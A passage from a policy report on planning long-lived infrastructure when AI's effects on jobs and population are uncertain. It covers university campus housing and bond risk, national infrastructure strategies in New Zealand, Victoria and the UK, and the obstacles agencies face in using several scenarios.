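Phasing works less well where the first homes need expensive infrastructure. A new settlement may need a station, a substation and sewers sized for thousands of households before the first few hundred move in. Boroughs should therefore start with sites that existing lines and pipes can serve, and release each new site once people have moved into the previous one, rather than on a date set by the forecast.

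## University campuses

A university builds homes, offices and laboratories on one site and pays for most of them with money from the same students. A lecture hall, laboratory or residence may last 50 years or more. American colleges often borrow for about 30 years to build one, and a few rich universities have sold 100-year bonds. Both repay lenders from tuition, rent and research income. When enrollment falls, tuition and rent income fall together, so the university has less money to cover the cost of an empty residence.

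### Fewer young people, with or without AI

AI is only one reason why a campus might lose students. A planner can separate the causes by writing demand for beds as:

beds needed = young people in the recruiting area × share who enrol × share of students who live on campus

Past birth rates largely determine the number of young people, but AI could change the share of them who enrol. *Global Higher Education Enrollments ‘to Peak by 2036’* (Grove, 2026) describes a consultancy's study which projects that the world's population of 18-to-21-year-olds will grow until 2035. In the decade to 2046, the study projects that this age group will shrink by 52 per cent in China, 10 to 19 per cent in Britain and 1 to 9 per cent in the United States. Even if the number of young Americans fell by 9 per cent, the share who enrol would have to drop by about 12 per cent for student numbers to fall by 20 per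 cent. In China, the share would have to more than double to keep student numbers level.

Many American campuses were too big before AI could have had much effect. In 2023 they had room for about 8.5 million more full-time students, equal to roughly half the number enrolled, according to a TIAA Institute study described in *Report Urges Colleges to ‘Face the Facts’ About Excess Capacity* (Palmer, 2026). The study attributes the excess to factors including falling birth rates, doubts about the value of degrees, and students' preference for larger institutions.

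### Whether a degree still pays

AI could reduce enrolment by lowering what a degree adds to pay. College Board's *A College Degree Still Pays Off* (2026) reports that American graduates in full-time work earn on average about 60 per cent more than people who stopped at high school, a gap that has been stable for decades. But the New York Fed finds that a degree may not be worth the cost for at least a quarter of graduates. People who expect to be in that group are the most likely to stop enrolling if the gap narrows.

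In jobs exposed to AI, schooling already earns a little less. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, compared American wages in the most and least exposed quarters of occupations before and after ChatGPT appeared. They argue that AI makes knowledge cheap if a school can write it down and teach it, while judgement that comes from practice stays scarce. Each year of schooling had raised pay in the exposed occupations by 7.5 log points, a measure close to a percentage. That return fell by 0.55 points relative to the other group. For a four-year degree, this changes the gain in pay from 35 to 32 per cent:

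e^(4 × 0.075) − 1 = 0.35

e^(4 × 0.0695) − 1 = 0.32

A loss of that size would not empty many campuses. The comparison is also within occupations, so it leaves out much of what people gain when a degree gets them into a better-paid occupation.

New graduates have fared worse, in line with the payroll evidence on young workers. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that Census Bureau economists found graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and started on 13 per cent less pay. The effects shrink as careers progress, but the economists don't yet have enough data to know how long they last.

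Students seem to be changing subject more than giving up on university. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no general move away from degrees exposed to AI. Computer science has lost students while engineering has gained them, although the Census economists rank both among the most exposed subjects. A Goldman Sachs analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) notes that students have historically taken a few years to respond to the job market, and thinks they may be moving faster this time. If so, it is harder to plan a computer science building that will take five years to open.

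### AI teaching and adult students

AI might also teach people who would otherwise have come to a campus. The evidence that it helps students learn is fairly good. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. When tested without AI, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Students who had mostly made AI write for them showed no gain a week later. The students used GPT-4o, an old model, so a current one might do better. But they all worked in a supervised room at a college, and the experiment didn't test whether AI could replace the college.

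A few providers are trying to teach degree courses mainly with AI. In Britain, a new institution called LSI has won the power to award degrees and planned to start with six master's programmes. AI tutors do most of the teaching and human academics oversee it, according to Future Campus' *Masters students to be taught with AI in UK* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Degree-awarding powers for new provider with AI-taught courses* notes that student demand is unclear. New America's *The AI College* (2026), an investigation of the AI-taught Maestro University, found widespread frustration among its students. If such courses catch on, they will probably compete first with online and master's programmes, whose students fill few campus bedrooms.

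Adults who need to retrain could replace some of the missing school-leavers, but enrolment figures show no surge yet. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, report that American undergraduate numbers rose 0.6 per cent in autumn 2026 and community college numbers 1.2 per cent, while master's enrolment fell 3.7 per cent. New limits on graduate loans took effect the same year, so the fall in master's students may have nothing to do with AI. Even a surge might not justify much construction, because adults with jobs and families mostly need classrooms in the evening, when many are empty, and already have housing.

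### Laboratories and campus life

AI could increase demand for laboratories if it produces more ideas than scientists can test, or reduce demand if simulations replace some experiments. For now, money is the tighter limit, because a university that builds laboratories in the expectation that AI will speed up science still needs funding for the research. The credit rating agency Moody's forecast modest declines in overall federal research funding for fiscal 2026 and 2027, in a passage quoted by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection.

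The social side of campus life may be the hardest part for AI to replace, but it is also hard to measure. In a survey for the TIAA study, 56 per cent of potential students preferred a college with at least 10,000 students. They mentioned social opportunities, but also a wider choice of courses and better access to jobs, so the survey can't show how many would pay to live on campus if they could learn just as well at home. In a future where few people work, some might study for pleasure and to be with other people. Whether they could afford $12,000 a year for a room would depend on how governments distribute the income from AI.

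### AI in credit reports and campus plans

Credit rating agencies judge whether universities will repay their bonds, so they have good reason to ask about AI. In *Rating Agencies Forecast Gloomy Outlook*, the journalist Josh Moody (2026) reports that all three big agencies expect 2027 to be a hard year for American higher education. Their shared reasons include falling enrolment, rising costs and federal policy.

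The agencies have treated AI in different ways. In December 2025 Fitch noted that AI-driven changes in jobs might influence demand for degrees, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Policy Headwinds Weigh on U.S Higher Education Outlook* (2025), but it still expected universities to spend more on maintenance and housing. *AI tools enable more sophisticated data breaches, heightening cyber risk* (Moody's, 2026) treats AI in American universities as a cybersecurity problem rather than a threat to enrolment, because criminals can use it to steal data and many universities lack formal rules for their own use of it. The clearest case of an agency treating AI as a risk to enrolment is in Australia, where Moody's warned in January 2026 that AI could weaken demand for law and accounting degrees, according to AcademicJobs' *AI Threat to Graduate Employability Puts Australian Universities at Financial Risk*.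 Lawyers are giving lenders similar advice, and a June client alert from the American firm Kutak Rock (2026) lists AI, demographic decline and federal cuts among the changes to the risk of university debt.

Campus designers more often discuss AI as a tool or as something to house. *Planning with Clarity* (2026), in the trade publication Spaces4Learning, recommends using AI to combine data on enrolment, room use and repairs. Another Spaces4Learning article, *Higher Ed is Betting on New Buildings While Quietly Undermining Their Campuses* (2026), warns that AI programmes may need new data centres and much more power.

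A brief search for campus plans and bond disclosures from 2025 and 2026 found no building that a university had cancelled, shrunk or redesigned because AI might reduce enrolment, but the search was too small to show that universities ignore the risk. Some plans could easily include it. Michigan Tech's planners tested several future scenarios that covered enrolment and how the university delivers its programmes (Michigan Tech, *The Campus Master Plan Project Team*). The University of Oklahoma began its first comprehensive plan in March 2026 and allowed 18 months for it (Spaces4Learning, *University of Oklahoma Announces New Campus Master Plan*, 2026), which leaves time to add a scenario with fewer students.

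### A residence hall with a 30-year bond

A simple debt calculation shows how much such a future could matter. Suppose a university borrows $60 million at 5 per cent to build a hall with 500 beds, and repays the bond in equal amounts over 30 years. Each year it owes:

60 × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰) = $3.90 million

Running the hall costs another $1.2 million a year, whether or not the rooms are full. At $12,000 a bed, a full hall would bring in $6 million, so rent covers the costs when occupancy reaches:

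(3.90 + 1.20) ÷ 6.00 = 85 per cent

In a normal year, students fill 475 beds (95 per cent) and the hall makes about $600,000. If enrolment falls by 20 per cent and the number of residents falls by the same share, students fill 380 beds and the hall loses about $540,000.

The university may breach its bond contract well before that, because these contracts often require income after running costs to exceed the annual payment by some margin. If the margin is 10 per cent, the university is in breach once the hall's occupancy drops below about 92 per cent. William Jessup University in California has disclosed a breach of this kind, according to Octus' *Small Colleges Face Mounting Credit Stress as Enrollment Further Deteriorates*.

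A university with older halls can protect the new hall's income by closing an old one whose debt it has already repaid, but it can't protect its tuition income in the same way. If it has 5,000 students who each pay $20,000 after discounts, losing a fifth of them costs $20 million a year, about 37 times the hall's loss. Although the hall's loss is much smaller, the bond payment is one of the few costs the university can't cut.

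Even if enrolment doesn't fall for 20 years, the university will still owe half of the $60 million, because early payments on the bond are mostly interest. A 100-year bond that pays only interest until the end would cost $3 million a year. The hall would then break even at 70 per cent occupancy, so it could still cover its costs after the fall. But if the building lasts 50 years, the university will pay interest for another 50 years on a hall that no longer exists, and then have to repay the $60 million.

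### Buildings that can change use

The university could reduce the risk by building housing that people other than students would rent. Suppose the first design has small bedrooms along corridors with shared bathrooms, which suit students and hardly anyone else. A second design has ordinary flats and costs $63 million. If student numbers fall, the university lets the 95 newly empty beds to hospital staff and other tenants for $10,000 each.

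| $ million a year | Corridor hall, normal year | Corridor hall, 20% fewer students | Flats, normal year | Flats, 20% fewer students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from students | 5.70 | 4.56 | 5.70 | 4.56 |
| Rent from others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Running costs | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Bond payment | 3.90 | 3.90 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Left over | +0.60 | −0.54 | +0.40 | +0.21 |

The flats cost $195,000 more a year and bring in $950,000 in a year when students are scarce, so they are worth building if the university expects to need other tenants in more than about a fifth of years. In a small college town, local rents may collapse when the students leave. If they fell to $5,000 a bed, the threshold would rise to about two fifths. American tax-exempt bonds also restrict private use of the buildings they pay for, so the university should check before borrowing that it could let the flats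 to outsiders.

A large lecture hall is a poor choice of teaching building, because recorded or AI-led teaching could replace lectures more easily than seminars or laboratory classes, and a windowless room with a sloping floor is hard to use for anything else. A plain block with tall storeys, strong floors and spare ventilation shafts could start as classrooms and become laboratories later. Turning laboratories into classrooms wastes money, because fume cupboards and drains are expensive and classrooms don't need them. The designer has to allow for later changes of use at the start, as with offices that might become homes.

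### Building, leasing and sharing

Some universities should still build. The preference for large institutions favours those that are already big, and a university that turns students away for lack of rooms loses tuition as well as rent. The study that Grove describes projects that the youth population will grow by 84 per cent in Angola and 73 per cent in Tanzania by the mid-2030s, so not building would be the bigger risk there. Old laboratories will also wear out regardless of how AI develops.

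Easy borrowing is a much weaker reason to build. When Emerson College in Boston sold $88 million of bonds in January 2025, investors placed orders for more than $900 million, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Investors Rush to Buy Near-Junk College Bonds Even as Risks Grow* (2025). Those investors wanted a higher return than safer bonds offered, and their orders don't show how many students will want a room in 2050.

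Where enrollment is flat or falling, a university should look for existing space before building. Winthrop University (2026), in South Carolina, has set out to consolidate the space it uses and to lease, repurpose or dispose of the rest. Colleges that close also leave buildings behind, and in Massachusetts alone Hampshire College and Anna Maria College are winding down. But empty buildings in Massachusetts don't help a crowded university in Texas, and repairing an old building may cost more than constructing a new one.

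A university that needs 475 beds now can also build for the number it is fairly sure of and lease the rest. If it builds 400 at the same cost per bed and leases 75, it could pay landlords up to about $13,600 a bed and do as well in a normal year as with the 500-bed hall. If enrolment then falls by 20 per cent, it can end the leases, and the remaining 380 students will fill 95 per cent of the smaller hall, which covers its costs with about $480,000 to spare. This works only if the leases are short and nearby landlords have rooms to let, so a university in a remote town may have to build for everyone or admit fewer students.

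## National infrastructure strategies and the obstacles to using several futures

Utilities, cities and universities plan within budgets and rules that governments set. Some governments also publish a single strategy covering every kind of infrastructure, which they could use to consider how AI might affect roads, schools, hospitals and power lines together. New Zealand, the Australian state of Victoria and the UK have each published one since June 2025.

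| | New Zealand | Victoria | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | November 2025 | June 2025 |
| Horizon | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| Money | Just over NZ$20 billion a year, rising to more than NZ$40 billion by the 2050s | A$65–75 billion for 45 recommendations | At least £725 billion |
| Role of AI or digital technology | AI adds to demand for electricity and data networks | Digital tools help government build and run its assets | Measures for the technology industry |
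| Approach to uncertainty | A range based on growth in population and the economy | Recommendations meant to suit different futures | Certainty for investors |

### AI in the New Zealand and Victorian strategies

New Zealand's plan, written by the independent New Zealand Infrastructure Commission, contains the most detailed forecast of demand. Its chapter *Aligning investment with long-term needs* lists eight drivers of spending, including population growth, worn-out assets, natural hazards and new technology. The Commission expects the country to need infrastructure worth about 6 per cent of GDP a year, with a range of 5 to 7 per cent. The chapter does not mention AI, but it describes how electricity created demand for a whole new network. In the 1920s, New Zealanders voted to borrow the equivalent of about NZ$1,600 each to bring electricity to their towns, with more than 85 per cent in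 favour on average.

The plan does mention AI when it covers electricity and telecoms. The New Zealand Infrastructure Commission's *Accelerating electricity investment for growth and decarbonisation* lists AI, through data centres, as one of several technologies that affect demand for power. But the main forecast, that electricity use must grow by about 60 per cent by 2050, and the estimate of NZ$26 billion in extra investment both come from the country's emissions targets.

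A single large AI customer could upset that forecast. The modelling behind it has New Zealand generating 71 TWh in 2050 if it meets its targets and 59 TWh on a reference path. A 2 GW data centre, the size that Meta first planned in Louisiana, would use the whole difference if it ran at 70 per cent of full power:

2 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = 12.3 TWh

New Zealand could then reach the higher total without replacing any petrol or gas, and would need still more power stations to meet its climate targets. It has some protection, because generating companies are investigating projects totalling four times the country's existing capacity and can choose which to build as demand becomes clearer.

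The New Zealand Infrastructure Commission's *Telecommunications* expects AI and mobile technology to keep investment high, and warns that rapid progress makes demand hard to forecast. Its forecast rises slowly, roughly in line with the economy. Neither chapter identifies a sum of money that depends on AI.

The technology industry wanted the plan to treat AI as a tool as well. In its submission on the draft, AI Forum (2025) asked the commission to recognise that technology could reduce the number of extra workers that infrastructure needs. The request is reasonable, but AI could also change how many people use the infrastructure.

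Infrastructure Victoria's *Victoria’s infrastructure strategy 2025–2055* (2025) goes further in principle, aiming for recommendations that "produce good results in different possible futures". Infrastructure Victoria's *How we developed the strategy* lists the research behind it, which includes five patterns of urban growth and several scenarios for the energy transition. None of the listed studies is about AI's effect on work or population. The one on digital technology is about infrastructure productivity, and the strategy recommends piloting digital tools for designing, building and running government assets.

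The Victorian Government's *AI Mission Statement* describes AI in much stronger terms, as "reshaping entire industries and institutions". If ministers believe this, they should want to know what it means for the trains and schools they are about to pay for. Their infrastructure adviser has influence, since the government has implemented or made progress on more than 80 per cent of the adviser's 2021 recommendations.

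About three quarters of the cost of the new recommendations is for social housing, kindergartens, schools, public transport and hospitals. Much of this would probably be useful whatever AI does to office work. The rail extensions are more exposed to changes in office work, because their value depends on where people live and how often they travel.

### The British case against a central scenario

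The National Infrastructure Commission, a former UK advisory body that looked up to 30 years ahead, took several futures seriously. It argued that policy built for a central scenario prepares the country for an unlikely future. A central scenario usually combines the middle values of many forecasts. Each value may be the best guess available, but they are unlikely to all be nearly right.

Suppose a scenario has five assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being close enough. If they are independent, the chance that all five are close enough is:

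0.8⁵ = 33 per cent

If each assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right falls to 3 per cent. These figures are higher if the assumptions tend to be right or wrong together, but they never exceed the chance that the least likely assumption is right.

One objection to the commission's argument is that a plan can work well in a future its planners did not expect. A replacement water main will be useful whether the population grows by 5 or 10 per cent. The argument matters most where forecasting errors don't cancel out, as with the parking garage, where gains from high demand could not make up for losses from low demand. A planner who uses a central scenario should at least check for such cases.

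In April 2025 the government merged the commission with the body that oversaw major projects to form the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority. The government kept the idea of a long-term plan across sectors, and the new strategy adds hospitals, schools and housing to the transport, energy and water that the commission studied. But the strategy now covers ten years, and will end before HS2 is due to carry its first passengers. Jones (2025), then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, told Parliament that the government would fund at least £725 billion of infrastructure over those ten years.

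"Uncertainty" has also changed meaning. In the UK government's *10 Year Infrastructure Strategy Working Paper* (2025), it refers to unclear government plans, which have put off investors and raised costs. HM Treasury therefore promises "certainty and stability". *The 10 year Infrastructure Strategy* (2025), by the trade body techUK, similarly focuses on what techUK's members can expect, and highlights the announcements that matter to technology companies.

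Investors reasonably complain about uncertain plans, because a contractor won't train tunnelling crews for a programme that ministers may cancel next year. Ministers could offer some certainty by committing to renewals for ten years, while releasing money for expansion in stages. The New Zealand Infrastructure Commission's *Draft National Infrastructure Plan* notes that demand for renewals is easier to predict than demand for new roads and schools, because it depends mostly on what a country already owns. Officials could also test the larger projects against several futures, as British transport planners do with their department's common scenarios.

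### Why so few planners use several futures

American transport agencies provide the best evidence on what gets in the way. The National Academies' *Developing a Guide for Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026) includes a survey from early 2023 with 136 usable replies, mostly from state and regional agencies. Respondents could name more than one method:

| Method | Respondents who use it |
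|---|---|
| Scenario planning | 67 |
| Risk management | 64 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 49 |
| Contingency factors | 32 |
| Trade-off and exploratory analysis | 24 |
| Monte Carlo (repeated random sampling) | 15 |

Scenario planning is therefore fairly common, but it often means three or four stories about the future. The methods closest to robust decision making are near the bottom of the table. Answering was voluntary, and people interested in uncertainty were probably more likely to respond, so agencies in general may use these methods even less.

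Of the 67 people who answered a question about obstacles, 34 per cent mentioned decision-making, including disagreements among partners and attachment to old habits. Funding came next at 25 per cent, followed by data and deep uncertainty itself at 19 per cent each, staffing at 16 per cent and tools at 15 per cent. Better software alone would not resolve the decision-making problems.

Software and computing time are still problems for a small agency. If its travel model takes ten hours to run, modelling a thousand futures would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year on one computer. If the agency used a fast approximation of the model, as Vancouver's transport authority did, and needed only 100 runs of the full model, those runs would take six weeks on one computer or about two days on 20. The agency would also need someone who can build the approximation and judge when it is wrong. AI systems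 can now write much of the code, which should make this cheaper than it was in 2023, but staff still have to understand the result.

Participants in the National Academies' focus groups reported that many leaders avoid discussing uncertainty because they fear looking indecisive, while their staff are busy with urgent work. Agencies also find it difficult to reconsider projects that have spent years in preparation, and a minister who has announced a railway has little to gain from examining futures in which it goes unused.

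The Eno Center for Transportation, an American research organisation, asks why trials have not become normal practice, even though the federal highway agency has promoted this kind of modelling since 2015. It lists pilots in Sacramento, Vancouver, Houston, Oregon and Boston. The influences it examines include leaders, boards, regulators, consultants and the lack of any requirement to use the methods. Agencies get no extra money for spending a year testing their plans.

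The Eno Center for Transportation's *Highlights from Eno's "Planning in the Age of Uncertainty"* recommends federal support for research, then incentives and conditional funding for projects that planners have tested against several futures. American governments spend about $290 billion a year on transport, so applying these methods to even 5 per cent of that spending would affect roughly $15 billion. The centre also reports that the pilots have protected agencies from building too much or too little, but it is early to conclude that because Sacramento's study, for example, concerned conditions in 2036.

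Conditional funding could help if the funder required plans to consider at least one future that differs in kind from the usual forecast, such as a growing economy with fewer jobs.

### Explaining a range

Two of the National Academies' case studies show that the public can accept a range of estimates in some settings, but that planners may be afraid to present one in others. Ohio's transport department estimated its funding needs under several futures. According to the National Academies, the range gave critics less to attack than a single number would have, and led to better conversations with decision-makers about funding, including the declining value of the fuel tax.

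In Hampton Roads, a region of coastal Virginia, planners scored individual projects under several scenarios. They worried that showing every score would confuse the public and elected officials, so they published averages, as the National Academies report. The average removes the information that the scenarios were meant to provide:

| Invented project | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Average |
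|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway tunnel | 95 | 60 | 25 | 60 |
| Bus lanes | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 |

The two projects tie, although one does badly in a third of the scenarios. Adding each project's lowest score to the published list would reveal this difference.

Ohio probably had the easier task, because it was discussing a total budget, whereas Hampton Roads was ranking projects that each had local supporters. Hampton Roads staff reported that the exercise took much more work. The planners still found it worthwhile, because they could show residents that the plan had considered their concerns, and their call for projects attracted far more public interest than before.

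Ohio also sorted its actions into four groups: monitor, accelerate, launch and defer. The department assigned the first three groups to named parts of the organisation and asked them to report every year. Deferred actions also need an owner, so that someone is responsible for noticing when the reason for waiting no longer applies.

### Rules that ask for one number

Legal requirements can push even planners who are willing to use several futures back to a single forecast. Planners in Hampton Roads, like those in the Bay Area, must list the projects their region can afford with its expected revenue. A major project must be on that list before it can enter the region's short-term funding programme.

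Suppose a region expects $10 billion in revenue by 2050, but only $8 billion if AI reduces commuting and fare income. The agency has to choose one figure for its project list, and it has a reason to choose $10 billion because every project's supporters want their project included. The rule is meant to stop agencies from promising projects they can't pay for, which is sensible, but its protection against overspending is only as good as the revenue forecast.

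The agency can obey the rule and still prepare for less money. It could divide the $10 billion list into $8 billion of projects that it would start in either case and $2 billion that it would hold until the revenue arrived. The projects it holds should be those that perform badly in the poorer future, not simply those with weak supporters.

Victoria's law creates a different problem. It requires the state government to respond to Infrastructure Victoria's recommendations, which are actions to start within five years, but not to its eight "future options", which the state will probably need later. One of these is to extend Melbourne's trains to new suburbs in the north and south-east. The government can therefore leave a project that should wait for better evidence without any official answer, even on whether to protect the land. Infrastructure Victoria could avoid this by recommending the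 land purchase and keeping construction as a future option.

Governments also want departments to work from the same assumptions. Infrastructure Victoria recommends that the state agree on one set for population, jobs and land use, require each department to plan with it, and use the finished plans to decide which projects to fund. Without shared assumptions, the education department could waste money building schools in a suburb where the transport department expects no growth. But departments could share three futures as easily as one, and the treasury could then see which projects each department would need in all three.

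### Ten questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can find many of these weaknesses in an infrastructure plan without running a model. The questions below apply to a single project or a national strategy, although a strategy may leave cost and contract details to each project.

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does AI enter the demand forecast? | It has a separate chapter on innovation | It changes jobs, population, travel or power use, with numbers |
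| How do the futures differ? | Low, medium and high growth | At least one combines fast growth with fewer jobs |
| How much demand does the project need? | "We expect strong demand" | A number, such as 210,000 commuters a day |
| What is worth building in every future? | Everything on the list | A first stage that is useful on its own |
| What would it cost to stop or change the rest? | Nobody has asked the contractor | A price at each stage of the contract |
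| What evidence would change the plan? | "We will keep this under review" | A measure, a trigger value and an official who must act |
| Would there be time to respond? | The next review is in ten years | The response is faster than the fastest decline tested |
| Who pays if users don't come? | Taxpayers, because no contract covers it | Named parties who have agreed to the risk |
| Do the discount rate and the benefits assume the same growth? | They come from unrelated forecasts | Yes, separately for each future |
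| Who chose the futures and options? | The project's promoter | An independent body that published all the results |

New Zealand's plan does well on several of these. The independent New Zealand Infrastructure Commission wrote it and received more than 2,700 pieces of feedback on the draft. The plan gives priority to maintaining and renewing existing assets, which most futures would require. The draft advised infrastructure owners to protect land and add capacity gradually, and the commission's *How we developed the plan* confirms that the core themes stayed largely the same in the final version. Commercial electricity companies build only when they expect a profit, so they carry much of the risk that demand will be lower than expected.

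The main weakness of the New Zealand Infrastructure Commission's analysis is its range of futures. The Commission explains in a note that spending of 5 per cent of GDP goes with low growth in both population and the economy, and 7 per cent with high growth in both. The range therefore leaves out futures in which the economy grows quickly while the population grows slowly or fewer people work.

That combination would also make the GDP benchmark misleading. The draft equates two percentage points of GDP with NZ$8 billion, which implies an economy of about NZ$400 billion in 2025. If the economy grew by 3.5 per cent a year for 30 years, the rate American economists expect in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, GDP would reach about NZ$1,120 billion. The roughly NZ$41 billion the commission forecasts for 2055 would be less than 4 per cent of that, while 6 per cent would be NZ$67 billion a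 year. A minister who relied on the historical share could conclude that the country was building far too little, even if emptier roads and offices meant it needed less.

It is generous to assume that New Zealand will sustain that rate for thirty years, and the commission uses the share of GDP to check affordability, not as a target. But the check works only if demand for infrastructure grows roughly in line with the economy, and AI is one of the few things that could make them grow at different rates.

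The plan is also weak on triggers. The draft recommended regular updates to the forecasts, but the commission dropped the recommendation from the final version because it can make the updates without anyone's permission. It can, but a new forecast does not oblige a minister to act. The commission could add a future with fast growth and falling employment to its next update, show the effect on each sector, and state what change in employment or travel would lead it to advise postponing new roads.

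New Zealand's infrastructure plan may last long enough for this to matter. Threlfall (2026), in *Why New Zealand's new infrastructure plan is likely to survive political cycles*, reports that all the major parties back it and that the government has supported all 16 recommendations, at least in principle. Such agreement is rare, and it helps anyone building a hospital over ten years, but it also gives politicians less reason to question an assumption they have all accepted.
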